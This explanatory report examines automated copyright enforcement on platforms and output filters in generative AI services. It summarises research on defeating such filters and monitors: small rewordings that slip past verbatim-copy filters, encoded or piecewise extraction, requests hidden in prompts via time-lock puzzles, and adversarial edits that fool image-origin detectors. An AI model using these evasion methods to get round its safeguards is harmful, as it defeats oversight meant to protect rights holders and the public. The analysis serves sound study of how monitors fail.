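In November 2026, Meta announced Content Protection for Instagram after comedians complained about AI copies of their routines. The copyists used real stand-up videos to control the movements of AI-generated characters, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta announces "Content Protection" for comedians robbed by AI* (2026). The comedian George Brett Olson found his material performed by a cartoon woman and said Meta did not respond to his many reports.

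Instagram's tool alerts eligible creators when it finds visual matches. They can track the copy, hide it or add a link crediting the original. Meta had not said who would be eligible. The A.V. Club wrote, in its own words, that Instagram "cannot guarantee its success". Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said only, "We will not get everything right at first".

Visual matching seems poorly suited to the copies that prompted the complaints. If someone replaces the comedian's face, body and voice, only the words, the timing and perhaps the gestures remain. Meta is separately running a limited test of script detection, which looks for a comedian's jokes in AI videos. This could find a copied routine whatever the character looks like. It could also match two comedians who independently made the same obvious joke, even though neither would have a copyright claim against the other.

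### The Samantha Shokin case

Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. She put it on SoundCloud and later on YouTube, where it got about 125,000 views in four years. She then discovered that DJs had used her voice in dozens of tracks, one of which had more than 4 million views. They had bought it in a sample pack from a company called Loopmasters. The distributor apologised, said it had not known, and gave her royalties, Gault reported for the news site 404 Media.

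In October 2026, YouTube removed her own video and gave her a copyright strike after a company called Media Nov Records filed a copyright complaint. A channel with three strikes can lose all its videos, and its owner cannot open another channel, according to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*.

Shokin filed two counter-notifications. YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* lists public-domain material among the reasons for filing one, and the folk song was in the public domain. YouTube refused both times, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder. She and Loopmasters tried to reach Media Nov by email and telephone, but nobody answered.

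These refusals kept the dispute from reaching the stage at which the claimant would have had to sue to keep the video down. After Gault contacted Media Nov, the company blamed its spam folder for its silence and asked Shokin for original audio files and other proof of ownership. Minutes later it withdrew the complaint, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). It explained that the video had not "generated revenue or received views", but said that it was giving up no rights and intended to take legal action. The video returned about 24 hours later.

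The withdrawal ended the case without anyone having to decide who owned the recording. According to YouTube's *Retract a copyright removal request*, the platform restores the video and clears the strike when a claimant retracts a request.

Media Nov told Gault that it runs 500 channels. Those he examined contained AI-generated pictures and repetitive electronic music. The company says on its website that it began in 1996, but corporate records show it was founded in 2025. It advertises automated takedowns and AI-powered music recognition, but it did not say which work in its catalogue had led to the complaint, so it is unclear whether software found Shokin's video. The complaint was a legal removal request, since it involved a strike and counter-notifications, whereas a Content ID claim usually doesn't affect the uploader's account.

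### Wrong matches and wrong owners

Leaving aside parody and licences, an automated claim can be wrong in two ways. The software may treat two different items as the same (a wrong match), or it may correctly match the items when the claimant has no right to the material (an ownership error).

Shokin's case could have involved either. If Media Nov's catalogue included one of the dance tracks that sampled her, the software could have correctly matched her voice in both recordings and produced a claim against the singer herself. If the catalogue contained another singer's version of the song, the software may have confused the two performances. Media Nov suggested a third explanation when it mentioned Philip Koutev, a composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. An arrangement of a public-domain song can have its own copyright, so the song's age alone would not rule out that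 claim. Media Nov said it held "certain rights" in the musical content but withdrew the claim without showing what they were.

Better matching would help only in the second of these situations. Let m be the share of claims that involve a wrong match, and w the share of correct matches in which the claimant lacks the rights. Then

share of claims with either error = m + (1 − m) × w.

If both are 1%, just under 2% of claims are wrong. Perfect matching reduces m to zero and leaves 1%.

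Better matching can increase the number of ownership errors. Suppose someone falsely registers a song that appears in 1,000 lawful videos. A system that finds 60% of the copies makes 600 wrongful claims, while one that finds 95% makes 950, so the false registration becomes more profitable. Any technique that helps a detector recognise altered copies has the same effect.

To reduce ownership errors, platforms have to check the claimant. YouTube could have noticed that Shokin's video was older than the company complaining about it. A new company can buy the rights to old recordings, so this would not have proved her case, but it would have been a good reason to ask for the contract before removing the video. An identity check like the one for likeness detection would solve only part of the problem. A selfie video is good evidence that someone has the right to complain about the use of their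 face, but no equivalent exists for a recording. Even technical evidence may not settle who owns a recording, because rival watermarks can support two people's claims to it.

### Deliberate false claims

Some claimants know that they don't own the work. *‘I terminated this channel’*, by OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists, describes how false complaints led YouTube to remove the channel of a news outlet called Monitori. The man behind the complaints confirmed to a reporter that he had terminated the channel and offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 per video. YouTube later restored the channel. Days after the YouTube removal, Facebook removed Monitori's page because of another false claim, from someone reporters could not identify, and restored it when Monitori objected.

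The three-strike rule makes this kind of extortion possible, because complaints about a few videos can be enough to get a whole channel removed. Members of the Partner Program get seven extra days before removal. Counter-notifications can also put the removal on hold if YouTube forwards them to the claimant and they bring the number of strikes below three. But YouTube did not forward either of Shokin's first two counter-notifications.

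### How common are wrongful claims?

The best independent data on the content of takedown notices dates from 2013. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from 108 million requests sent over six months that year, most of them to Google Search. In 4.2% of cases, the targeted material did not match the work named in the notice. More than a quarter of the requests raised questions about their validity, such as whether the notice identified the work properly or the use might be fair. The 4.2% figure counts mismatches, which a reader of the notice can often spot, but a reader usually cannot tell whether the sender owns the work.

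YouTube reported that in the first half of 2021, more than 8% of the videos that people asked it to remove through its public web form were the subject of abusive requests, at least thirty times the rate for its restricted-access tools. The difference suggests that screening claimants reduces abuse, although the established companies that pass screening may also have less reason to cheat. Both rates are probably too low, because they include only abuse that YouTube recognised.

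For Content ID, YouTube's answer to critics is that uploaders dispute very few claims, 0.51% in 2025. Claims that failed after a dispute made up roughly 0.35% of the total. To get from there to the share of wrongful claims, one would have to know how many uploaders with a good case bother to dispute. If half of them do, the share is about 0.7%. If one in ten does, it is about 3.5%, or 87 million claims a year. (These estimates treat every successful dispute as a wrongful claim, which overstates the number somewhat.)

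Creators' complaints suggest why people might not dispute claims, but they can't be used to estimate the missing fraction. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analysed 135 videos in which YouTube creators discussed copyright enforcement. Many criticised false claims that ignored fair use or were made for some other motive. People who make such videos are unusually angry and willing to argue in public, so they are a poor guide to how everyone else responds.

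YouTube could estimate the error rate much better by asking claimants to document their rights for a random sample of undisputed claims. A few thousand claims would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 0.7% from one of 3.5%, and the sample would include claims that uploaders never noticed or didn't dispute because they feared a strike.

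## Output filters in generative services, and the limits of judging outputs alone

The company behind a chatbot or an image generator can run an output filter and block a copy before the user sees it, whereas YouTube has to judge files that other people made. If the filter wrongly blocks a lawful picture, the user gets a refusal instead. Section 512's counter-notice and Article 17's complaints procedure don't help the user, because both are for people who have uploaded something.

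### What a service can check

| Check | What the service needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A list of names, or a classifier trained on unwanted requests | Copying that the request doesn't mention |
| Exact text overlap | An index of protected text or training text | Copies with small changes |
| Similarity to registered pictures or characters | References and a threshold | Works that nobody registered |
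| A second model acting as judge | Written instructions and more computing time | Cases that the judge gets wrong |

A prompt check takes the least compute because it can stop a request before the model runs. It might have caught the requests in the Munich lyrics case, where GEMA asked ChatGPT for the chorus of a named song. It can't catch the sofa that Stable Diffusion reused from its training data, because the prompt didn't ask for that particular sofa.

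A large model acting as a judge may recognize copied characters much better than a similarity score does, as CopyJudge did when tested against the descriptor SSCD. But each CopyJudge verdict takes at least six calls to a large model, which could cost more than generating the picture.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses of judges, though for harmful text rather than copied text. Model judges fall short of human judgment, and people can attack the judge as well as the model it supervises. If a developer tests a filter with a judge that works much like it, the two will tend to miss the same cases, and the filter may get a near-perfect score despite those misses.

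### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025) lists commitments that a company can sign to show that it has one. Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to ban infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users against them in the documentation. These promises apply whether the company builds its own product on the model or supplies the model to someone else.

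The code doesn't specify a similarity threshold or which safeguard to use. Its technical commitment covers only training content, so if a user uploads a photograph that the model never trained on and asks for a close imitation, only the ban in the terms of use applies. Rights holders can complain if a company breaks its commitments, and the company must handle the complaint diligently and within a reasonable time. The chapter gives users no similar way to complain when a filter refuses a lawful request.

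According to Communia (2025), which campaigns for the public domain, the final code no longer contains a measure against memorisation in the model and relies instead on safeguards against infringing outputs. The Munich court, however, held that the lyrics stored in OpenAI's models were unlawful reproductions. If that ruling survives the appeal, a company could have a perfect output filter, follow the code fully and still infringe copyright in Germany. The code states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

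The European Commission (2026) says that its AI Office checks all providers' compliance with the underlying article of the AI Act, so a company can't avoid supervision by refusing to sign. The Commission is also finishing a study of a possible registry, based partly on digital fingerprints, where rights holders could record that they don't permit training on their works. Output filters could in principle use the same fingerprints as references, though that isn't the registry's stated purpose.

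### Blocking exact copies

The best-documented text filter is the one in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. By 2022 it offered an option to "block suggestions matching public code", which suppressed a suggestion if about 150 characters matched a training example. That is about 25 words of English prose, more than twice as long as the eleven-word extract that the EU's Court of Justice said could count as partial reproduction.

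Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found that Copilot's filter was easy to get past without knowing how it worked. Superficial changes to the style of a request, such as French variable names, were enough to make Copilot produce well-known code in the new style. The filter sometimes failed even when the prompt wasn't designed to evade it. When given ordinary text that appeared many times in public data, Copilot continued it with a changed capital letter, a small mistake or different spacing, and the filter let it through.

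GitHub had not published the exact mechanism, so Ippolito and colleagues built their own stricter filter, MemFree. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token. The output therefore never contains such a run, and the user still gets an answer.

The check has to be fast, so MemFree stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions turn each run into positions in the row, and the software sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a new run, it checks the bits at that run's positions. If any bit is 0, the run is not in the store. If all are 1, it probably is, although other runs may have set the same bits by chance. With 10 bits per stored run and seven hash functions, about 0.8% of runs that are not in the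 store would match by chance. For a training set of roughly 800 gigabytes, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes.

MemFree blocks any run of ten tokens that matches its store, but near-copies still get through. Changing one token in every ten is enough to avoid a match, and it leaves 90% of the original wording in place. When MemFree blocked the exact continuation, models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued with the memorised text, although they had not been instructed to evade the filter.

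Ippolito and colleagues measured the effect on models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of words. They treated scores above 0.75 as near-copies. MemFree greatly reduced how similar outputs were to the originals, especially for passages that appeared many times in the training data, but the average score was still about 0.6 for every size of model. MemFree could also still allow some verbatim copying, because in these experiments its store held only runs that occurred at least ten times.

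A filter could look for near-copies instead, but it would block more legitimate text. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their 0.75 threshold could produce many false positives if a service used it as a filter. Matching short runs of text causes a similar problem, since many ten-token phrases are in common use. The book extractions of 2025 suggest that the more pressing problem at the time was getting filters to stop even long, nearly exact copies.

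### Judging meaning from outputs

Better matching would catch more near-copies, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge what an output means. Their three arguments rest on different assumptions.

The most general argument concerns outputs that are computer programs.

1. Whether a program is permitted depends on what it does when it runs.
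2. Some behaviours are permitted and others are not.
3. Programs can run for any length of time and use unlimited memory.
4. By Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, no procedure can then decide correctly for every program whether it is permitted.

A program could be written to run a calculation and print a protected novel only if the calculation finishes. A filter that could always tell whether such a program prints the novel could also tell whether any calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

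Real computers don't meet the third assumption, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A service can also refuse any program it fails to analyse, and a filter can classify almost every program correctly even if it can't do so for all of them. Most disputed outputs in copyright are not programs, and a filter can compare a picture with a reference without running anything.

The argument about encoded text applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can transform its answer in any way the user asks, that an encoded copy is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it, and that the filter has access only to the output, not to the user's decoding method. Under these assumptions, any permitted sentence could be an encoding of a forbidden one, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

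The assumption about encoded copies probably holds for copyright, since a compressed recording of a song is still a copy of it. The assumption about what the filter knows is less likely to hold, because most generative services can check the prompt along with the output, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover filters that do. The proof also counts decodings that nobody would find useful. A rule that turns "good morning" into a whole chapter has to contain the chapter, so the user must already have it. Encryption is more realistic, because its rules are short and work on any text. A service could respond by refusing to produce text that looks random, though this would inconvenience some legitimate users.

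Glukhov and colleagues' last argument is that people can combine permitted pieces into something forbidden. This requires a user who knows how the pieces fit together and a filter that judges each one separately. For example, a 50-word quotation from a novel may be lawful, but 1,600 consecutive quotations of that length make up an 80,000-word book. The argument holds for any filter that allows at least two different outputs, if the model will use them to answer yes-or-no questions about a hidden text. At 8 bits per character, extracting the same novel this way would take nearly four million answers, which makes the method impractical for a text that long.

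Many deployed filters probably judge each output separately, but they don't have to. A company that requires users to log in could record which passages each account has received. Glukhov and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, including access controls and user monitoring. A user could still get around the record by using several accounts, and the company would have to keep more information about what all its users read and write.

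### Filters that run with less computation than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that are weaker than the model they protect. Their main result concerns prompt filters and uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One such puzzle asks for

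r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Solving it means squaring r a total of t times, one after another. Someone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Take n = 33 (3 × 11), r = 2 and t = 5. The solver has to calculate 2, 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The setter knows that exponents can be reduced by multiples of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so 2³² leaves the same remainder as 2¹², which is again 4. The saving is trivial here but enormous when t is in the billions.

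The proof hides a forbidden request inside an ordinary-looking prompt.

1. The sender encrypts the request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key.
2. A small language model writes the prompt. Such models choose words partly at random, and the sender replaces the random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look just as random.
3. The large model works out the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
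4. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

The conclusion requires that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary a great deal, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the model has been built to check for hidden requests. Deployed filters often meet the speed condition, because a filter that used as much computation as the model would roughly double the computation needed for every answer, but CopyJudge shows that some do not. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an ordinary image generator doesn't solve cryptographic puzzles in its prompts. Ball and colleagues describe their model as contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

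Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters applies even to filters that run longer than the model, up to a limit. But it requires a model and a measure of harm built for the purpose, and the measure counts an output as harmful because of a message locked inside it. The researchers note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Copying is often visible in the output, and a picture that nobody can recognise as Mickey Mouse does little harm to Disney. The theorem therefore matters less for copyright than for outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee.

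They also consider filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, and prove that if a watermark can survive a certain set of edits, a hidden request can survive a filter that makes those edits. Progress on durable watermarks would therefore also help people evade these filters.

### Telling an image's origin from its pixels

A platform that wants to label AI-generated pictures faces a different problem, since it often has only the pixels. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proves exactly how well the best possible detector could do against someone who edits pictures to disguise where they came from. Let P be the distribution of genuine pictures of the kind being imitated, and let Q be any distribution that an evader can produce by editing pictures from another source. Then

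largest possible gap = min over Q of ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The gap is the detector's average score on genuine pictures minus its average score on the most successful disguised ones. The sum runs over all possible pictures x.

Suppose that pictures are either smooth or grainy, and that 30% of photographs and 80% of generated pictures are smooth. Without editing, the best detector flags every smooth picture, so the gap between the shares of generated pictures and photographs it flags is 0.5. An evader who can add grain can make half of all generated pictures grainy, leaving 30% smooth. The two distributions are then identical, so the gap falls to zero and no amount of training would help. Passing off photographs as generated pictures would require removing grain, so if the evader can only add it, the gap stays at 0.5.

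The theorem assumes that the detector has only the pixels. A generative service doesn't need to detect its own outputs, because it made them, and watermarks and signed metadata give other detectors more to work with. Yao also didn't estimate the limit for realistic pictures, so it could be high or low. The theorem has little bearing on copying, too. Someone can remove every trace of the generator from a picture without changing what it shows, but a disguised copy has to stay recognisable, so a good enough judge can recognise it too.

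Real detectors can fail well before they reach the theoretical limit. Yao tested detectors based on CLIP, a network that links pictures with text. For each detector, Yao trained an imitation on the detector's outputs and used it to plan the edits. The table shows the share of edited pictures that the detectors attributed to the wrong source when each colour value could change by at most 8 of 255 levels.

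| Detector | All scores | One score | Most likely source | Yes or no | Yes, no or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CLIP classifier | 100% | 91% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Two-layer CLIP classifier | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Existing CLIP detector | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested | 9% |

Hiding the scores did little to stop these attacks, but letting the detector give no answer stopped nearly all of them. Yao cautions that this doesn't prove the detectors are robust, since a different attack might do better. In a related test with three possible sources, retraining a detector raised its accuracy on unedited pictures from 52% to 87%, but at least 97% of edited pictures still fooled it, even with changes of at most 2 levels. The attacks worked less well on a detector of a different design. Edits planned against CLIP features made 45 of 117 generated pictures pass as real,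 but none of 122 real pictures pass as generated. Yao did not test any commercial service.

### Near access-freeness

A developer can also try to limit what the model is able to produce, so that less depends on the filter. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a standard called near access-freeness. For each protected work C, it compares the model p with a "safe" model that had no access to C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

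p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x).

The same bound applies to the total probability of all outputs substantially similar to C. If a safe model would produce a particular 50-token passage once in 10¹⁵ attempts, then with k = 20 the real model could produce it at most about once in a billion attempts.

To build such a model, a developer can split the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train one model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to 1. An output that only one model has memorised gets a low probability, because the other model would rarely produce it. If Z is the total probability the two models share, then k = log₂(1/Z). When they share half, k is 1, and the combined model is at most twice as likely to copy a work as the model that wasn't trained on it.

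This protection can fail completely when the models share very little. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas of a poem, one model always answers with the poem, and the other would produce it with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The poem is then the only answer they have in common, so scaling its probability up to 1 makes the combined model recite it every time. The inequality still holds with k = 50, but the bound is then 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰ = 1, which rules nothing out. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that some training methods lead to this result. Fixing k at a low value prevents it for a single prompt, but each answer can still reveal up to k bits, and the paper proves that a user could recover an entire training set over many prompts.

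Near access-freeness also offers no protection when the user supplies the work. If a user puts a poem in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will repeat it too, so the real model can do the same and still meet the standard. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. The standard would therefore not stop anyone from uploading a photograph and asking for a close imitation.

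The legal objection is that the standard measures the wrong thing. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* cites Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who point out that a copyist can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue that standards of this kind are too strict because they limit every output that depends on a work, even one that only repeats its facts or ideas or lawfully parodies it. If a discovery appears in only one article, a safe model trained without that article would almost never state it, so the protected model could rarely state it either. They argue that such standards are also too lenient, because a safe model that never trained on a novel may have trained on another book that copied the novel's dialogue.

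Choosing a more permissive safe model does not remove the problem. Elkin-Koren and colleagues prove that if a protected work influences its own safe model, it must influence the safe models for all other works. A developer therefore can't let one safe model learn a painting's unprotected ideas while keeping the painting's influence out of the rest. Vyas and colleagues themselves write that their method can't rule out infringement in all settings. The objection is strongest against using near access-freeness as a legal definition, and weaker against using it to reduce accidental copying.

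*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proposes protecting careful users instead. Let β be the chance that a user would copy a work by accident with a model that never had access to it. The aim is to keep the chance of copying with the real model below some limit κ. Differential privacy, a way of training that restricts how much any one item can change the model, achieves this if no more than one item in the training data derives from any protected work. The risk is then at most about

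κ = e^ε × β × N,

where N is the number of protected works behind the data and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs β to be about 3 in a billion. (The paper's own example gives about one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor e^ε, here 148.) It conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. The condition on the data is harder to meet, since thousands of web pages quote or retell a book like *Harry Potter*.

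### Removing works from the training data

The most direct way to limit a model is to train it without the protected works. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a trained model doesn't store each work in a separate place in its parameters, so a work can't simply be deleted like a file. The reliable method is to remove the work from the data and retrain from scratch, which is often too expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods approximate retraining, but nearly all those with mathematical guarantees were designed for classifiers, which sort things into categories, and the guarantees don't carry over directly to generative models.

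Even perfect removal wouldn't guarantee different outputs. In Bogen and colleagues' example, a developer removes every copyrighted image of Spider-Man and the model can still draw something that resembles him. Models combine what they learn from many sources, so a developer can't remove the general idea of a man in a red and blue web-patterned suit by deleting particular pictures. The example is based on reasoning about how models generalise, not on measurements, so it doesn't show how often this would happen or how close the resemblance would be. Removal should work better for long passages of text, which a model is very unlikely to reconstruct by chance.

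Removing a work from the training data could still matter in court even when the outputs look the same, because a US rights holder has to prove access as well as similarity. A developer with complete training records could argue that the model never had access to the work. That argument would be weaker if the data still contained fan art or reviews with long quotations. It also wouldn't help a user who knew the character and asked for him.

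Bogen and colleagues don't expect output filters to close the gap completely, partly because a filter can't control what people do with a result. The same drawing of Spider-Man might be lawful in a classroom discussion of copyright and unlawful on a T-shirt, and the service has to decide whether to block it before either use happens. A developer who uses both removal and filtering also has to keep some record of the removed works, such as their fingerprints, so that the filter can compare outputs with them.

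## Does the record of rights enforcement carry over to other AI harms?

Monitors similar to those that screen for copied songs and pictures also screen for images of child abuse, sexual deepfakes, dangerous DNA sequences and instructions for making weapons. The failures of copy detection may therefore be a warning about monitoring for these more serious harms.

1. Rights enforcement poses the same task as other output-level monitoring: deciding from an output whether it belongs to a forbidden class, when some people adapt their outputs to avoid detection.
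2. In rights enforcement, adaptive evaders win cheaply.
3. They win because reference lists are incomplete, the boundaries of the forbidden class are blurred, retries are free, and many models run where the monitor cannot reach them. The same causes are present in other harms.
4. So output-level monitoring alone is not robust against those harms either.

"Robust" here means the monitor keeps working against people who know about it and try to evade it. The conclusion applies only to output monitoring used by itself, so a filter may still be worth having alongside other measures.

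### Is it the same task?

Misuse monitors and copy detectors both usually produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold. When real cases are rare, most flags from either are wrong unless the false-positive rate is tiny. The two are most alike when the monitor compares items with a list of known ones, and less alike when the forbidden class is something like "dangerous chemistry", which has no original to compare with. Rando and colleagues point out that harmful content has no formal definition, and that non-experts struggle to judge whether instructions for a bomb would yield a useful design.

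Evaders also face different constraints. A pirate has to keep a film watchable, which rules out most ways of altering it, while someone who wants dangerous instructions can use them in any wording. Tests of image classifiers usually limit the evader to small changes to a given picture, but Rando and colleagues find no meaningful equivalent for chat models, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. In this respect, the copyright record may make monitoring look easier than it is for other AI harms.

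The larger difference is in what counts as success. A film studio that blocks 97% of pirated uploads has solved most of its problem. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability d, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts gets through is

1 − dᵏ.

If a monitor detects 97% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 26% for ten attempts and 95% for a hundred. A studio can tolerate missing three pirated copies out of a hundred, but a monitor meant to prevent a catastrophe fails if it misses the one attempt that causes it.

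The formula assumes that the person can keep trying. If a ban or an arrest follows the first flagged attempt, the chance of success falls to 3%, because the first attempt has to work. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but someone who finds a reliable way past a monitor can reuse it. The detection rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a monitor can prevent a rare disaster.

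### How many people adapt?

The evaders who nearly always beat copy detectors mostly had full knowledge of them. In DualShield's tests, before its defence was added, evaders with that knowledge (white-box) beat the hashes 98.6% of the time, and those without it (black-box) only 20.6%. Platforms and AI companies that keep their detectors secret mostly face black-box evaders. Black-box access can still be enough when a service is poorly defended. For example, researchers spent $2.44 to recover three-quarters of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

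Many people make no effort to evade detection, even when the penalties are severe. Thorn, a nonprofit that supplies detection software, reports in Thorn's *2026 mid year update advancing child safety* (2026) that it processed about 1.1 trillion files in the first half of 2026 and found 1.4 million suspected images or videos of child sexual abuse. People who share such files have every reason to disguise them, yet the software still recognised these. (The count does not show how many it missed.)

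Suppose a monitor misses 5% of items from people who don't adapt and everything from people who do. If 1% of offenders adapt, it misses about 6% overall. That would be a good result for a film studio, but it is less reassuring for harms that require skill, because the people capable of causing a catastrophe are probably more likely to study the monitor. Adaptation can also spread, since one expert can write a tool that alters pictures and thousands of people who don't know what a perceptual hash is can then use it.

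Adaptive evaders often win in rights enforcement, but evasion is harder for an outsider than the premise implies, and fewer people attempt it.

### Who gains from moving second?

The side that moves second can respond to what the other has done. An evader moves second against a watermark or a hardened picture, because the owner cannot change copies that are already in circulation. A platform moves second when it adds a newly discovered picture to its list and blocks later uploads. If people upload a picture n times and the platform lists it after the first k uploads, then

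share of uploads blocked ≤ (n − k) / n.

If people upload a picture 1,000 times and the platform lists it after the tenth upload, matching against the list can catch at most 99% of the uploads. It can't catch a picture that somebody makes for one occasion and uploads once, and generative models make such pictures much easier to produce.

Catching content late is only useful if the harm is still reversible. A platform that improves its detector can rescan its old files and remove what it missed, but an AI company cannot take back instructions that a user has already read.

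The two sides also have different costs. An evader who pays c for each attempt and succeeds with probability q spends on average

c / q

for each success. At five cents per generated picture and a 3% success rate, that is $1.67. If each failure instead costs the evader an account tied to an identity document, the same success rate means losing about 32 accounts for every success.

The monitor's owner has to check everyone's files, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. About one in 780,000 of the files Thorn processed was suspect. A false-positive rate of one in a million would have produced about 1.1 million false flags, nearly as many as the suspect files Thorn found. False flags limit how far the owner can lower the detection threshold to catch people who adapt.

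### What an AI company can do about retries

A company that runs its own model can make it harder for evaders to retry. Keeping the detector secret prevents them from using white-box methods, although PhotoDNA shows that a secret can eventually leak or be worked out. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the detector's mistakes. Ofcom is similarly concerned that platforms have to trust the integrity of hash databases whose contents may be hard to scrutinise.

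The company can also link many outputs to one account, which helps for the same reason that pooling many works strengthens a membership test. Suppose a weak classifier flags 20% of dangerous requests and 1% of innocent ones, and the company investigates any account with at least three flags in 20 requests. If flags are independent, it will investigate 79% of accounts that send only dangerous requests and 0.1% of those that send only innocent ones. With the same classifier, the account-level test catches about four times the share of real cases at a tenth of the false-positive rate.

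Flags often aren't independent, though. A vaccine researcher's questions may all resemble dangerous ones, so she could collect three flags in a morning. A determined user can also spread requests over several accounts. Identity checks would make this harder, but ordinary users would have to give up some privacy.

Finally, the company can suspend users, which makes repeated attempts riskier. YouTube's three-strike copyright rule also adds some risk to retrying.

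All of these measures use information from outside the output, such as who asked and what else they asked for, so they don't refute the claim that output-level monitoring *alone* is weak. They do show that the claim may matter little in practice when a company can combine a filter with accounts and suspensions. They don't help against a model that somebody runs on their own computer. As Rando and colleagues observe, that person can also retrain the model, and may not care if retraining damages its other abilities as long as it gives the harmful answer.

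### Images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to find and remove images of child sexual abuse, keeps a shared list of hashes. IWF's *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, of which 317,101 were new that year. Fifty-four of its members subscribed to the list. Ofcom's codes under Britain's Online Safety Act now require services to use hash matching to detect child sexual abuse material.

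A person assesses every image before its hash goes on the list, which avoids Content ID's problem with false registrations. Forbidden images are also much easier to define than copyright infringement, since nobody can license such an image or defend it as parody. Still, IWF's assessors sometimes cannot tell whether an older teenager is under 18 without intelligence from a government database.

The list works well for finding images that are already on it. The direct matching that IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes finds only exact copies, though perceptual hashes can also find near-duplicates. Neither method can find an image unless that image or a near-duplicate of it is already on the list.

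AI-generated images are a small but fast-growing part of what IWF finds. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 of them in 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also reports 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF assessed 6,310 images in the first half of 2026. That is 40% more than a 2025 total of 4,512, or 38% more than the 4,586 in IWF's annual data.

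These are counts of what analysts found, so they depend on where the analysts looked. The main American hotline, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), received more than 21.3 million reports in 2025, and well over a million involved AI-generated images, according to The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026). That is about 5% or more of NCMEC's reports, but the share isn't directly comparable with IWF's figures, which count images. Better detection by technology companies may also have contributed to the rise in reports.

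A hash of an old photograph does not help to find the new images, even though many of them show known victims. The IWF says its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they are familiar with the victim.

UK law treats realistic AI-generated images of child sexual abuse the same way as photographs, so platforms don't need to tell them apart. Police have to identify the genuine photographs, because the children in them may still be in danger. Some offenders also claim that genuine evidence against them is AI-generated, which the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls the "deepfake defence".

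Once an assessor has confirmed that an AI-generated image is illegal and realistic, its hash goes on the same list as the others. The list can then stop that image from circulating, but it can't prevent new ones from being made. Human assessment makes the list accurate but limits how quickly it can grow. IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos in 2025, or about 1,400 a day, while a machine that makes one image every five seconds can make about 17,000 a day.

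Many of these images come from people who run their own software. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes powerful hardware and workflows that can take months to master, while its 2026 report describes single applications that need minimal effort. A company's output filter can't stop someone who doesn't use that company's model. Britain has therefore also acted against the tools. Pandey reports that it is now illegal there to adapt a model to create such material or to distribute the adapted model.

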